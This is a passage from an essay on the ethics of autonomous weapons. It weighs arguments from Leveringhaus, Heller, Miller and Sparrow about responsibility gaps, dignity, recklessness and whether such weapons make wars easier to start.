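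Having many people involved does not excuse them all either, because one guilty person is enough to close the responsibility gap. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills police officers, the programmer could be liable if they knew of this weakness, even if the military officer who launched the weapon did not. After the first such accident, it would be much harder for anyone to plead ignorance.

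Leveringhaus questions why the responsibility gap should matter so much morally. On one view, a killing is permissible because the victim was liable to attack, and no one has to be answerable for it. States can also take responsibility when individuals don't. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians shot by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, even though he had left his base without authorisation and acted outside the chain of command.

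Compensation doesn't settle who was to blame. Miller (2025), much like Bellaby, spreads responsibility among the politicians, commanders and designers who knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable. Armies can also assign duties in advance, for example by making a named officer responsible for checking a signature against the civilian vehicles in the area.

The responsibility gap thus applies to older weapons too, and a landmine can be a harder case than the tank-hunting drone. If a mine explodes after thirty years in the ground, investigators may not even be able to find out which army laid it.

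### Dignity and respect

Some critics believe that being killed by a machine is an indignity, even in a lawful attack. Leveringhaus agrees that programming a weapon to kill civilians would violate their dignity, but so would bombing them deliberately. A robot with a flamethrower would be repugnant because of the flamethrower. An enemy soldier who dies because of a machine's micro-choice among permitted targets suffers no greater indignity than one killed by a mortar shell.

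Critics could reply that a mortar crew know what it is to lose a life and may lose their own, whereas a machine has nothing at stake. But NATO's pilots over Kosovo were also far removed from the people they killed, and Leveringhaus doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of life. If this kind of distance violates dignity, so does much of modern warfare, and the argument would support pacifism rather than a ban on one type of weapon.

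It is also hard to argue that being killed by a machine feels worse. Heller notes that people under attack from a distance usually can't tell whether a person or a program released the missile. He cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that a human killer could be worse, because the victim might die knowing that the killer could have taken pity and didn't.

Sparrow's argument from respect starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. An officer who launches a robot might still do this, so Sparrow turns to social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill expresses similar contempt, given how most people see it.

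Of the objections considered here, only this one clearly singles out autonomous weapons. A convention can condemn one weapon and accept another that works in much the same way, so the acceptance of mortars and cruise missiles doesn't refute the objection. But the objection is only as strong as the convention, and people may get used to these weapons. Much of their revulsion may also come from the belief that the machine decides who should die. If that belief is false of the tank-hunting drone, it is less clear why a commander who knows this should be bound by the convention. The convention is probably firmer for weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban anyway.

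### Recklessness

Leveringhaus's own main complaint is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. An autonomous tank might run over a civilian on the way to its target, or an autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. Leveringhaus considers it reckless to deploy them except in places such as extremely remote areas. Precision weapons may already have encouraged such recklessness, because armies trust them enough to use them over crowded cities, where accidents are bound to happen.

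Whether unpredictability is dangerous depends on what the commander can't predict. A commander who doesn't know which tank in an empty field the drone will destroy puts no civilians at risk, but one who doesn't know whether it will attack only tanks endangers everybody in the area. The charge of recklessness therefore holds if people merely hope the weapon will stay within its orders, but not if they have good reason to expect it to.

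Miller also treats unpredictability as a matter of degree. The risk may be acceptable if the weapon can't learn during a mission, carries a small charge, flies only a few kilometres and attacks trenches that civilians left long ago. He would still prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. Armies have an obvious reason to want them, since the enemy may jam the radio link, but that doesn't make the weapons any safer.

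Defenders might say that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus answers that machines can't replace soldiers in many tasks, that they are unlikely to perform any better at present, and that a fully armed weapon can do far more damage than one soldier. The judgement about performance dates from 2022, and recognition software has improved since. The point about damage still holds, especially if a thousand drones run the same faulty program.

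Older weapons can also be used recklessly, but their errors are limited in time, distance or number. A mortar shell may hit the wrong house, but it lands within seconds and not far from where the crew aimed, and they can correct the next shot if someone tells them where it landed. A cruise missile that goes astray has only one warhead. A drone that searches for hours can repeat its mistake in village after village until it runs out of weapons.

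Leveringhaus also worries that autonomous weapons could combine a landmine's persistence with the ability to hunt, and asks how anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas after a war ends. The 18:00 deadline in the tank order prevents this problem only if the drone stops hunting at that time even when it is damaged or out of contact.

### Easier wars

Autonomous weapons could also make it easier for governments to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. Heller finds this the most persuasive objection and thinks critics understate it, because a weapon that killed fewer civilians would also make war easier to start. The objection therefore gets stronger as weapons improve at sparing civilians. Leveringhaus is less sure that we can tell whether a technology leads to more wars, but worries about small, secret attacks. A stealthy weapon that needs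 no radio contact could destroy a research facility in another country without the public learning who sent it.

Heller points out that the objection also applies to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. He also finds it ethically questionable, because it asks states to keep their soldiers in danger so that politicians will hesitate to start a war, and soldiers will die if the politicians start one anyway.
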